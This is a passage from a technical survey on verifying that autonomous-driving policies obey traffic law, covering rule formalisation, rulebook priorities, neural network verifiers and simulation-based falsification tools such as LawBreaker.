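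Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, add an exception to the German red-light rule. A driver must stop before the line on red, but must make way for an ambulance on an emergency call. With shortened names, their formula is:

```
G( at_junction(ego) ∧ red_light(ego)
   → ( line_ahead(ego) ∧ stopped(ego) )
     ∨ ( priority_vehicle_behind(ego) ∧ crosses_line(ego) ) )
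```

They tested it on simulated scenes. In one, the car crosses the line on red to let an emergency vehicle through, and the monitor accepts this. They then edited the scene so that the car stays where it is, and counted this as a violation. The law requires the driver to make way, but the printed formula merely permits the driver to cross, so staying put does not violate it. A car standing behind the line satisfies the first branch of the "or", whether or not an ambulance is waiting behind it.

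Two formulas would match the rule more closely: "on red, with no emergency vehicle behind, stop before the line" and "with an emergency vehicle behind, make way". Both would need a predicate for the siren or blue light, which Manas and Paschke left out for brevity. Without it, a car may also cross the line on red for an ambulance returning to its garage.

The survey by Manas and colleagues gives the example of a base rule, "do not cross a solid line", with an exception for passing a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". The exception introduces another vague term, "caution", and whether the law contains such an exception is debatable. Prakken lists passing a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden, when there is no oncoming traffic, as illegal but socially acceptable. The answer may differ between countries, and a formula can encode only one answer.

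Some exceptions are not in any traffic code. Dutch law, for example, allows a driver to go through a red light when this is safe and necessary to get a wounded person to hospital. This follows from a general principle that people may break a criminal provision to protect a legitimate interest. Logics for rules with exceptions work well on exceptions already entered but, as Prakken points out, they cannot detect when a new one is needed.

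### Rules that conflict

Legislators foresee many conflicts and specify which rule takes precedence. In the Netherlands, traffic signs override general rules, temporary signs override permanent ones, traffic lights override signs about giving way, and an officer's instructions override all of these. Lawyers also have general principles, such as preferring a specific rule to a general one. These measures don't settle every conflict. Dutch drivers carrying out a special manoeuvre, such as reversing or changing lanes, must give way to all other traffic. This duty conflicted with the ordinary rules of priority until the Supreme Court decided in 2002 that the duty prevails.

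*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a conflict that no statute settles. Most people on a motorway with a 65 mph limit are driving at 80. A car that keeps to the limit may raise the risk of an accident, but so may a car that keeps up with the traffic.

If a specification joins all its rules with "and", every possible trajectory violates it in any situation where the rules cannot all be kept. The verdict "violated" is then useless to a planner, which must still choose a trajectory. Robustness doesn't help much, because it is the lowest score among the rules, and that score may come from a trivial rule violated by a large margin.

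### Prakken's three designs

Prakken concludes that traffic law should guide a self-driving car's behaviour but not be the only thing that governs it, because social conventions, common sense and the purpose of the journey also count. He then compares three ways of building such a car.

Under "regimentation", engineers design the car so that it cannot break the law, and check the design in advance against a separate legal model. This gives the strongest assurance, but is less useful when the car's surroundings are harder to predict.

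In the "reasoning" design, the car carries a formal version of the law and works out for itself what is lawful. Existing logics can handle the priorities and the coded exceptions but cannot interpret vague terms. Prakken doubts that programs that generate arguments from past cases could interpret them either, because the Dutch decisions on traffic liability are too varied to yield reliable advice for a moving car.

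In the "training" approach, which includes end-to-end policies, the car learns lawful behaviour from many examples. It may also learn conventions that nobody has written down, but the method does not aim to guarantee lawful behaviour, and developers have to validate the result by testing. Prakken argues that even this approach needs a formal specification of the law, because otherwise the tests rest on an unstated and possibly incomplete understanding of the law.

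### Ranking the rules

Rulebooks are the best-known answer to conflicts between rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed them at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a score, with zero for full compliance and higher scores for worse violations. Each rule has its own measure, which might be the number of seconds above the limit for a speed limit, or the kinetic energy that reaches people's bodies for collisions with them. The scores are meant to specify what the car should do when it has to break a rule.

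The rulebook also ranks the rules. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that x violates less. When the ranking is complete, this works like alphabetical order, with outcomes compared on the top rule first and on each lower rule only if they tie on all the rules above it.

Suppose a lorry is parked just past a bend and juts into the lane. The speed limit is 50 km/h, a solid line divides the road, and the oncoming lane is empty. A car comes round the bend too late to stop. In trajectory A it brakes, stays in its lane and hits the corner of the lorry at 15 km/h. In trajectory B it crosses the line for 40 m at 60 km/h, which takes 2.4 seconds.

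| Rule | Measure | A: stay and brake | B: cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | impact speed | 15 km/h | 0 |
| Stay in lane | time over the line | 0 | 2.4 s |
| Speed limit | time above 50 km/h | 0 | 3 s |

If the rules are ranked collision, lane, speed, the car takes B, even though B breaks two rules (lane and speed) and A breaks only the collision rule. Swapping lane and speed doesn't change the choice, because only A breaks the top-ranked rule. If either lane or speed is ranked first, the car takes A and hits the lorry.

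The lower-ranked rules matter once both options avoid the collision. Another trajectory, C, crosses the line at 50 km/h and never exceeds the limit, but it spends 2.9 seconds over the line. If lane-keeping ranks above speed, the car chooses B over C and speeds to spend half a second less on the wrong side of the road. If speed ranks higher, it chooses C. Under a complete ranking, the smallest gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one.

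Wongpiromsarn softens this with thresholds, counting any violation below a rule's threshold as zero. With a threshold of three seconds for crossing the line, B and C tie on that rule, and C is then chosen because it does better on the speed limit. The same paper also addresses uncertainty about how other people will react. Slowing down near a crossing, for example, makes a pedestrian more likely to step out. The planner therefore compares the risk of violating each rule, which can be measured as the average violation, the worst case or the average over the worst few per cent of cases.

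If the car had seen the lorry in time, it could have stopped behind it and scored zero on all three rules. The rulebook would then rank waiting above both B and C for as long as the lorry stayed there. It needs a fourth rule against staying blocked, and the rank of that rule determines whether the car ever crosses the line. In an overtaking example, Censi and colleagues rank this rule highest.

A ranking can be incomplete. Wongpiromsarn's example is a rulebook that might leave the safety of property and the safety of animals unranked against each other. If two outcomes differ only on those rules, neither is better, and the developer may choose. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) removes this freedom by sorting the rules into classes of equal rank and putting the classes in a complete order.

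A planner can use such an order by looking for the trajectory that breaks the least important rules by the least amount. Researchers call this minimum-violation planning. The planner in *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) plans the next four seconds of driving this way every tenth of a second. It found a better trajectory than an earlier method in 13 of 15 versions of a scene in which another car cuts in. Rulebooks can also rank the trajectories that a neural network proposes, since the comparison does not depend on where a trajectory came from.

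The ranking of the rules is a choice of values. Censi and colleagues simulated a car that meets two oncoming vehicles, one of them in the car's own lane, and can't avoid hitting one. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. Treating collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse than those caused by others protects the company from blame, but it made the car stay in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

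One production rulebook had about 15 rules. Its developers estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

### The coded rule or the careful driver

There is a case for making machines follow the coded rule strictly. A person who crosses a solid line makes one decision and is responsible for it. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) point out in *Mind the Gaps* that the makers of a self-driving car have to settle its general rules of behaviour when they build it. A company that tolerates mild speeding has therefore decided in advance to let every car it sells break the law. Traffic law is also more precise than most law, because strangers have to coordinate quickly. But strict obedience has drawbacks, as the case of Google's slow car showed. Manas and colleagues add the example of a car that never edges forward at a four-way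 stop and may wait there indefinitely.

The rival view is that lawful driving is whatever a court would accept from a careful driver. Sartor and colleagues want one code of conduct for people and machines, with manufacturers liable if a car performs worse than a human taking due care. In the Netherlands, this standard is often stricter than coded rules. A motorist who hits a cyclist or pedestrian is liable unless the accident was beyond the motorist's control, and Prakken reports that courts seldom accept this defence. They expect drivers to anticipate cyclists without lights and people who suddenly cross the road. A policy could therefore satisfy every coded rule and still fall short of the court's standard because it didn't slow down near a bus stop.

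Sartor and colleagues built a small simulation of how such judgments might work. A monitor records a "potential violation", such as a vehicle entering a junction on red, and a second program, the validator, classifies it as punishable for an ordinary car or excused for an ambulance. The validator checks whether the coded rules permit the action, so it excuses only what somebody has already coded as an exception and does not yet exercise judgment as a court would.

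On the strict view, "verified" keeps its usual meaning, but the stated set of behaviours has to exclude situations in which the rules conflict, because no policy could satisfy all the rules there. A rulebook would let those situations be included, but it changes what has to be proved. Whether a trace satisfies a temporal-logic formula depends only on that trace, whereas showing that a policy broke the least important rule by the least amount requires comparing the trace with everything else the car could have done.

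On the careful-driver view, nobody can verify a policy against the law itself, because courts settle part of the law's content only when they rule. Prakken suggests that a designer can partly avoid this problem by choosing behaviour that complies with a vague term, without knowing the term's full legal meaning. If the car always leaves a gap so long that no court would call it insufficient, a proof that it keeps that gap establishes compliance under any plausible reading of the law. This works only when extra caution is harmless. Google's 25 mph cap was a cautious choice of this kind, and it conflicted with the rule against impeding traffic.

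Someone with authority has to rank the rules, and to set the number where the law limits a value from both above and below. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability after public debate, with the remaining choices left to manufacturers. Prakken suggests that government and industry develop standards together, perhaps drawing on the guidelines that insurers use to settle claims among themselves. Mehdipour and colleagues found no consensus in 2023 on how far automated cars should follow ranked rules. Without an official version, a company that calls its policy "verified" has to say which constants, exceptions and priorities it used, and a court can still reject them.

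## Proving that a neural network obeys a rule

Once a developer has settled a rule's constants, exceptions and priorities, a proof would be the strongest evidence that a policy obeys it. Programs called neural network verifiers produce such proofs by calculating with the network's weights instead of running test drives. They work well on small networks, and on some large ones if the set of inputs is narrow enough.

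### What a verifier takes in and returns

A verifier needs the network with all its weights, a set of inputs, and a condition on the outputs. For a braking network, the task might be to prove that the brake command is at least 0.5 for every distance between 5 and 10 metres and every speed between 10 and 15 m/s. An outsider who can test a car but has no access to the network's weights can't use this method.

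The verifier looks for an input in the set whose output breaks the condition. It either proves that there is none, returns one as a counterexample, or stops without an answer, usually because it has run out of time. In the yearly contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, stopping without an answer earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

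Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a proof is harder, because it may consist of millions of calculations inside the verifier, and the verifier can have bugs. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and one for the winner. They want every tool to eventually output its proofs in a form that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer running the network rounds at every step, so the two can disagree when an output is very close to the limit.

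### Exact solving

Most of the networks in this field consist of layers of ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged ("on") and turns a negative number into zero ("off"). Between the ReLUs, the network only multiplies by weights and adds. For any given on/off pattern, the whole network therefore reduces to linear equations, which standard software can solve. One exact method is to check every pattern.

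A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 on/off patterns, or about 10^90. Reluplex, which Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, avoids checking most of them. It extends the simplex method, a classic procedure for linear problems. At first it treats the number entering each ReLU and the number leaving it as unrelated. It then repairs the pairs that don't fit the ReLU function, and considers "on" and "off" separately only where repairs keep failing.

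The test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. The original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time on every network.

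### Bounds and branching

Most of this progress comes from computing bounds, which are limits that the output cannot cross, and splitting the problem only where the bounds are too loose. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the idea:

```
y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5),   with x between 0 and 1
```

Suppose the rule is that y never exceeds 0.6. When x is at most 0.5, the second ReLU is off, so y = x. When x is above 0.5, both ReLUs are on, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The true range of y is therefore 0 to 0.5, and the rule holds.

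The simplest verifiers track only the lowest and highest value at each point in the network. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. Their difference, y, is therefore at least 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 1 − 0 = 1. These interval bounds are correct, but an upper bound of 1 doesn't prove that y stays below 0.6. The bound is too loose because it combines the first ReLU's value at x = 1 with the second's value at x = 0.5 or below, and x can't have both values at once.

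Splitting the range at x = 0.5 fixes this. In the lower half, the second ReLU is always off, so y equals x and lies between 0 and 0.5. In the upper half, both ReLUs are always on, so the verifier can simplify x − (x − 0.5) to 0.5 before substituting numbers. Without this simplification, plain interval bounds would still give 0 to 1 for the upper half.

CROWN, which several leading tools use, keeps formulas of this kind throughout the network. Where it can't determine whether a ReLU is on or off, it encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. In the example, ReLU(x − 0.5) is never below the line x − 0.5 and never above the line 0.5x. So y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, and at least x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which is never negative. These lines give the verifier the exact range without splitting.

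In a larger network the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up, and the verifier has to branch. It can cut the range of an input in half, or treat an undecided ReLU as on in one branch and off in the other. Halving input ranges works for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. Halving the range of each of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour photograph would give 2^150,528 pieces, so for images the tools mostly branch on ReLUs. Each split can double the work, and the number of pieces can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

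### How large the networks can be

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered the yearly contest in 2025. The 2026 contest had 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

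The table gives the winner's results on five groups of tasks.

| Network | Size | Inputs in each set | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 300 neurons | Ranges of five flight variables | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photo classifier (VGG16) | 138 million parameters | One photo with changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor object classifier | 0.5–7.4 million parameters | Views from a camera that moves very slightly | 93 | 6 | 1 |
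| Image generator plus distance estimator | 0.5–68 million parameters | Small ranges of distance and of four noise values | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifier | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | One photo with small changes to every pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Network size alone doesn't determine whether a tool can prove that a network obeys a rule. All 18 tasks on VGG16, the largest network in the contest, ended in proofs, while no tool proved anything about the much smaller traffic-sign networks. Part of the reason is that the sign networks round internal values to +1 or −1, and if the bounds on such a value include zero, they don't determine which way it rounds. The networks also often broke the rule. In 36 of the 45 tasks, α,β-CROWN found a slightly altered photo of a German road sign that the network misclassified.

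### From one output to a whole drive

All these tasks concern a single pass through a network, whereas traffic rules apply to a whole drive in a closed loop. To prove something about a drive, the verifier alternates between the network and a model of the car. It bounds the network's output for every state in the current set and puts those bounds into the equations of motion. The result is a reachable set, which contains every state the car could be in a moment later. If no reachable set contains a state that breaks the rule, the rule holds for as long as the calculation runs. (Some systems compute such sets during the drive and use them to override unsafe actions.)

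Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, use a simple model of a car braking behind a stopped vehicle. Every 0.1 seconds it updates the distance d and the speed v:

```
new d = d − 0.1·v
new v = v − 0.1·(k·u + a)      (but never below 0)
```

Here u is the network's brake command (between 0 and 1), k is the strength of the brakes, and a is the deceleration without braking. The car starts 6 to 8 m away at 6 to 6.4 m/s, with k between 8 and 10 and a between 0.3 and 0.55.

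Suppose the verifier computes that u lies between 0.4 and 0.6 for all these states. The deceleration is then at least 8 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 3.5 m/s² and at most 10 × 0.6 + 0.55 = 6.55 m/s². After one step, the distance is between 5.36 and 7.40 m and the speed is between 5.35 and 6.05 m/s. The range of speeds has widened from 0.4 to 0.7 m/s.

This new set includes combinations of distance and speed that can't occur. If the network brakes harder at short distances, the nearest cars have slowed down the most, but the set still pairs the shortest distance with the highest speed. The next step starts from this oversized set and enlarges it again. A smaller starting set reduces the error, so verifiers often split it and check each piece separately.

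Another contest, described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), compares four tools on 12 closed-loop problems, one of which resembles a traffic rule. A cruise-control network with five layers of 20 neurons sets a car's acceleration from five numbers, including the car's speed and its distance to the car in front. The car in front is 79 to 100 m ahead and starts to slow down. For five seconds, the controlled car must keep a distance in metres of at least 10 plus 1.4 times its speed in m/s, which is 52 m at 30 m/s. All four tools proved that it does, in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds.

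The scenario is mild because the car in front slows at about 2 m/s², while the German safe-distance formula allows for 10.5 m/s². The starting speeds also vary by only 0.2 m/s, so a full proof that the network obeys the rule would need many more such calculations.

On harder problems, accumulated error can make a proof slow or impossible. In a problem about docking a spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable sets computed by the tool CORA "exploded" over the 40 seconds and nothing could be proved. For a small drone, the tool CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. Training a network on whole sets of states instead of single points can make verification faster. CORA needed 2.3 seconds for a robot-navigation network trained this way, compared with 412 seconds for an ordinary one. None of the networks had more than a thousand neurons,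 and the list of solved problems had hardly changed since 2025.

### Describing a set of camera images

Camera images have no equivalent of a range such as "79 to 100 metres". For example, no known formula defines the set of all images of a stopped school bus, and such a formula would be a perfect detector of stopped school buses.

The most common substitute is to take one photograph and let each pixel change a little, as in the traffic-sign tasks. Such a set is easy to define, but it contains only slightly noisy copies of one scene and leaves out other scenes, such as the next bus along the road. Allowing larger changes does not help. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that a set large enough to include a night-time version of the photograph also includes images that no camera could produce. Sets based on camera movement are more realistic but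 have been tiny so far, and those in the table cover shifts such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

A second network can also generate the images. Geng and colleagues trained one to take in the distance and speed and output a greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels, like those from the camera in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They connected it to a small braking network. The combined network takes in numbers and outputs a brake command, so a verifier can treat it like the cruise controller.

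The rule is an STL formula that requires the car never to hit the stopped vehicle and to be no more than 3.5 m away from it after two seconds. The verifier computes the lowest and highest robustness that any trace in the reachable sets could have. If the lowest value is zero or more, every trace satisfies the rule, and if the highest is negative, every trace violates it. Otherwise the result is "unknown".

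How often the result is "unknown" depends on the time available. With interval bounds, the gap between lowest and highest robustness averaged 1.96 m, and each calculation took 0.13 seconds. CROWN narrowed the gap to 0.23 m but took 98 seconds. Geng and colleagues needed thousands of calculations, so they chose a method that gave a gap of 0.62 m in about two seconds. In a pole-balancing task, they also cut the unproved share of starting states from 21.88% to 8.18% in the same computing time by splitting along whichever variable most changed the network's actions.

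These proofs apply to a loop in which the generator has replaced the camera. In the braking task, drives with the generator differed from drives with CARLA's camera by an average of 4.45% of each variable's range, and the proof doesn't account for that difference. The generator produces only one picture for each combination of distance and speed. Geng and colleagues removed the random inputs that earlier generators used to vary the picture, because those inputs made the bounds much looser. The proof therefore doesn't cover a vehicle of another colour, or the same vehicle in the rain.

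### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

Ghalan and colleagues built their sets from pairs of simulated images. They trained four networks to steer from a camera image in CARLA, two for a highway and two for a city road. For each road, one network trained only in clear conditions, and the other also trained in fog, at night and in low sun. A separate controller held the car at 20 mph. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. The researchers kept them small because verifying larger networks takes more computation, and trained them to imitate a larger network that was not verified.

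At points along each route, the researchers rendered the same view twice, for example once in clear air and once in fog. They then blended the two, pixel by pixel:

```
image(s) = clear + s · (fog − clear),   with s between 0 and 1
```

The whole set now depends on one number, s, the strength of the fog. The verifier cuts the range of s into 16 pieces and uses CROWN to bound the steering angle in each.

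The rule comes from the width of the lane, which leaves the car 0.668 m to spare on each side. At speed v, a constant steering error Δ moves a car with wheelbase L sideways by v²T²Δ/(2L) in T seconds. With v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, an error of 0.84 degrees moves the car 0.668 m. The researchers based T on when simulated cars began to leave their lane on the highway. A network passes if the fog changes its steering by no more than 0.84 degrees on average over the route, even if s takes the worst possible value at each point.

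The verifier proved the rule for five of the 12 combinations of network and bad condition. In five of the other seven, the car left its lane in the simulator. The remaining two were the city network with mixed training, in fog and at night. The car stayed in its lane on these laps, but the researchers found a way to vary the strength of the condition from point to point that pushed the average over the limit. The rule is therefore false for these two, so a better verifier could not prove it either.

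The study also shows that checking only the full-strength condition can miss violations. For the city network trained in clear conditions, low sun at full strength changed the steering by an average of 0.37 times the limit, which would have passed. At 60% strength, the average was 1.87 times the limit.

However, that network also left its lane in the simulator on every lap the researchers attempted in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the bad result at intermediate strengths. But the laps used full strength, where the average change was well within the limit, so an average within the limit evidently doesn't guarantee that the car stays in its lane. One likely reason is that averaging can mask a short run of large errors. The city route has 133 points, 1.6 seconds apart. An error of ten times the limit at five neighbouring points and none elsewhere averages 0.38 times the limit,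 but by the researchers' formula it would take the car out of its lane. They also tried judging networks by their worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove well.

CROWN proves a bound on the average change in steering, but only simulation connects that bound to lane-keeping. Because the change is measured from the network's own steering in clear conditions, the proof would not reveal a network that steers badly in good weather. Blended images also may not affect a network the way real fog of medium density does. The researchers first tried a standard fog formula that reproduced CARLA's foggy images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's images than to CARLA's. They also had to leave out rain, because CARLA draws it with a random element that changes over time.

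### Proofs about a simpler stand-in

For larger systems, some researchers give up certainty. *QuantiVA* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025) fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to a driving system's behavior in a given traffic scenario. It then proves safety properties of the surrogate, which carry over to the real system with a probabilistic guarantee.

Such a guarantee typically includes two percentages, for example 99.9% confidence that the surrogate is accurate to within half a metre in at least 99% of cases. If the surrogate then never comes closer than half a metre to another car, the real system avoids a collision in at least 99% of cases. The other 1% may include crashes, so this doesn't prove a formula that begins with "always". The percentages also refer to cases drawn at random from the simulated scenario, and real traffic may produce the dangerous ones more often. Bounds computed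 directly from test runs have the same limitation.

Li and colleagues also use branching. They divide the possible versions of a scenario into safe regions, with different levels of guarantee, and unsafe regions with confirmed counterexamples. When they applied the method to InterFuser, a well-known research system, they certified five scenarios as safe and found three odd behaviours that ordinary testing would probably miss. InterFuser is much larger than the steering networks above, but it isn't strictly end-to-end. Guan and colleagues describe it as combining learned sensor fusion with "safety-oriented constraints".

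### Full-size driving networks

No published work has proved that a full-size end-to-end driving network obeys any traffic rule, and few researchers seem to be trying. Guan and colleagues classify end-to-end driving systems partly by how they are evaluated. Their list of evaluation methods ranges from replayed recordings to tests on real roads, but doesn't mention proof. Ghalan and colleagues call verification of such policies under realistic disturbances "largely unexplored".

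Size is one obstacle. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as VGG16, and the VGG16 proofs cover one pass through the network on slight variations of single photos. Verifiers have improved quickly since 2017, though, and may continue to improve. There has been less progress on defining the inputs, a problem that faster verifiers would not solve. A single image isn't enough for rules about giving way, because the proof must cover sequences of images in which other vehicles move and react. The braking study has one stationary vehicle, and the steering study covers only the car's position in its lane.

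Researchers have written German motorway and junction rules in temporal logic, but only the safe-distance rule has a close counterpart among these closed-loop proofs. The network in that proof has 100 neurons and takes no camera input.

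## Searching simulations for violations

Falsification searches for drives in which a policy breaks a rule. It works on any network that can run in a simulator, including full-size driving networks, which are still too large for proofs.

### Falsification as optimisation

A falsification tool describes each scenario by a list of numbers x, such as the ego vehicle's starting point, the speeds of the other cars, the time of day and the amount of rain. A scenario generator builds the scene from x, the simulator runs the policy in it, and a scoring program computes the rule's robustness ρ(x) on the resulting trace. A search program then picks the next x. Its task is an optimisation problem:

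```
make ρ(x) as small as possible, and stop when ρ(x) < 0
```

The search program cannot try every scenario. Ten parameters with ten possible values each give 10 billion scenarios, which would take a single simulator about 19,000 years at one minute per run. There is also no formula for ρ(x) that the program could solve. It can get a scenario's score only by running it, so it has to estimate from the scores so far where lower ones might be.

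Such guesses work only if the score changes gradually. If ρ recorded just whether the car ran a red light, all compliant runs would score the same and the search would be no better than chance. A margin, such as how far before the line the car stopped, distinguishes close calls from the rest.

### How LawBreaker searches

Sun and colleagues coded Article 38 and the other Chinese traffic rules for a falsification tool, LawBreaker, which first splits each law into the distinct ways of breaking it. For example, a car can break their yellow-light rule by failing to move off when it is already at the line, which holds up traffic, or by failing to stop when the line is still far enough ahead, which can cause a crash. A search that scored only the rule as a whole might find one of these violations and miss the other.

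Their example is a rule of the form "always, if a or b, then c". LawBreaker splits it in four steps:

1. It rewrites "if a or b, then c" as "not (a or b), or c", which means the same.
2. To break an "or", a trace has to break both sides at the same moment. Breaking "not (a or b)" takes either a or b, and breaking c takes "not c".
3. The combinations are "a and not c" and "b and not c".
4. One bad moment is enough to break an "always" rule, so "always" becomes "eventually".

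```
rule:      G( (a ∨ b) → c )
target 1:  F( a ∧ ¬c )
target 2:  F( b ∧ ¬c )
```

Suppose a is "the light is red", b is "a pedestrian is on the crossing ahead" and c is "the car is braking". A policy that brakes for every red light but ignores pedestrians can hit only target 2.

LawBreaker computes the robustness of the target violation instead of the law, so a higher score means a run is closer to a violation, and a score of zero or more counts as a violation. Under the law "always below 80 km/h", a run that peaks at 85 km/h therefore scores 5 instead of −5.

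LawBreaker's search imitates evolution. It starts with 20 random scenarios, runs them, and scores each run against every target. When a run hits a target, LawBreaker saves the scenario and removes that target from the list. For each remaining target, it keeps the scenario that has come closest so far. These scenarios become the parents of the next 20, with the closest ones more likely to be chosen. LawBreaker swaps some of the parents' settings and makes small random changes to settings such as positions, speeds and weather, while keeping every vehicle in a lane or junction. After 20 generations, it has run 420 scenarios.

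### What LawBreaker found in Apollo

Sun and colleagues tested versions 5.0 and 6.0 of Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, against 24 laws or parts of laws. Version 6.0 broke 14 of them and version 5.0 broke 12 of those 14. In one run, the car reached the line as the light turned yellow, hesitated, and then crossed on red. In others, it drove fast through heavy rain or fog, or hit a turning bus because it misjudged the distance while overtaking. Neither version broke the rules on reversing or on priority at junctions without lights.

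The search also produced 173 test cases with accidents, 77 for version 5.0 and 96 for version 6.0. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the deep learning model that makes decisions in version 6.0, which drives more aggressively. They say the violations caused the accidents, but their table marks a law whenever a run contains both an accident and a violation of that law, which is weaker evidence of cause.

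Apollo is a modular system, and these tests left out its perception. Its object detection was still under development, so Sun and colleagues followed the vendor's advice and fed Apollo the true positions of all objects from the simulator. The tests therefore couldn't reveal perception failures, such as missing a pedestrian in the rain. An end-to-end policy has no separate input for object positions, so testers have to render camera images and test perception and decision-making together.

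LawBreaker's evolutionary search did only modestly better than random scenarios. The 24 laws split into 82 targets. Depending on the scene and the version of Apollo, LawBreaker hit an average of 16 to 25 of them per search, and 420 random scenarios hit 80% to 97% as many. Apollo broke rules so readily that the search needed little guidance. Guidance should matter more for a better driver, whose violations are rarer.

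Later tools search faster. In *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use language models to turn the text of a law into a description of the scene in which a car could break it. They then group laws that concern the same stretch of road. Running a yellow light and running a red one, for example, both start with a car approaching a stop line, so a scenario that nearly produces one violation is a good starting point for the other. Their tool produced violations of all ten laws they tried, in an average of 5.1 minutes per law. VioHawk, the best earlier tool in the comparison, produced violations of nine, in an average of 9.0 minutes. *ROMAN* (2026) trains a neural network to generate scenarios, using 12,800 scenarios from LawBreaker as training data. Both new tools were again tested on Apollo.

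### Other ways to search

Evolutionary search can handle many parameters of different kinds, but it needs many runs. Bayesian optimisation is designed to need fewer. After each run, it fits a statistical model to all the scores so far. The model predicts the score of any untried scenario and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The next run uses a scenario where the predicted score is low or the uncertainty is high. This method suits slow simulators and scenarios with perhaps a dozen parameters. With many more parameters, the model needs so many runs to become accurate that the advantage tends to disappear.

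Either method may return a freak event, such as three drivers braking at the same instant for no reason. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) looks for the most likely failure instead. At each time step, a search program chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a sudden step by a pedestrian. A model of normal conditions gives each disturbance a probability. The program uses reinforcement learning to try to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure.

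Suppose sensor errors follow a normal distribution, in which an error of z standard deviations has a likelihood proportional to e^(−z²/2). Suppose also that either one error of 4 standard deviations or three successive errors of 1.5 would cause a crash.

```
one error of 4:       e^(−16/2)         = e^(−8)
three errors of 1.5:  e^(−3 × 2.25/2)   ≈ e^(−3.4)
```

The three small errors are about 100 times as likely, so an engineer should probably deal with them first. This ranking depends on how accurate the model of normal conditions is. If real sensor errors come in bursts, three in a row are more common than the calculation assumes.

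Lee first applied the method to a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars, and found more likely failures with deep reinforcement learning than with an older technique, Monte Carlo tree search. Lee also describes a variant that looks for situations in which one system fails and another doesn't. A developer could use it to check whether a policy lost any abilities when it was retrained.

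### Four end-to-end autopilots

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) tested the research systems InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive in the simulator CARLA. Only MILE's network outputs control commands directly. The others output trajectories, and InterFuser adds a hand-written safety module. The researchers calculated where the hardest decisions lie and put the car there, rather than using a temporal-logic search.

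At a junction or a merge, a driver has to decide whether to wait or go. The decision is easy if the other car is very near or very far away, so the tests concentrate on the distances in between. Li and colleagues measured how quickly each autopilot brakes and accelerates, and used this to work out when it can safely go. At their traffic lights, yellow lasts 3 seconds, all directions then stay red for 2 seconds, and the junction is 20 m long. A car approaching when the light turns yellow may go only if it can enter the junction within 3 seconds and leave it within 5. Transfuser never exceeds 4 m/s, so it covers at most 20 m in 5 seconds. That is too slow to clear the junction from any point before it, so Transfuser has to stop, and it did in every run.

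The tests always leave the car a safe option, and the same autopilot drives the other moving car, so a crash always points to a failure of that autopilot. The table compares the results with those of an earlier study that used the same method on four modular autopilots (Apollo, Autoware, and the ones built into the simulators CARLA and LGSVL).

| Manoeuvre | End-to-end autopilots | Modular autopilots |
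|---|---|---|
| Merging | All four could both wait and go safely, but two sometimes left the road | All four could do both, and none left the road |
| Changing lane | Three were too cautious to do it even when it was safe | One was too cautious |
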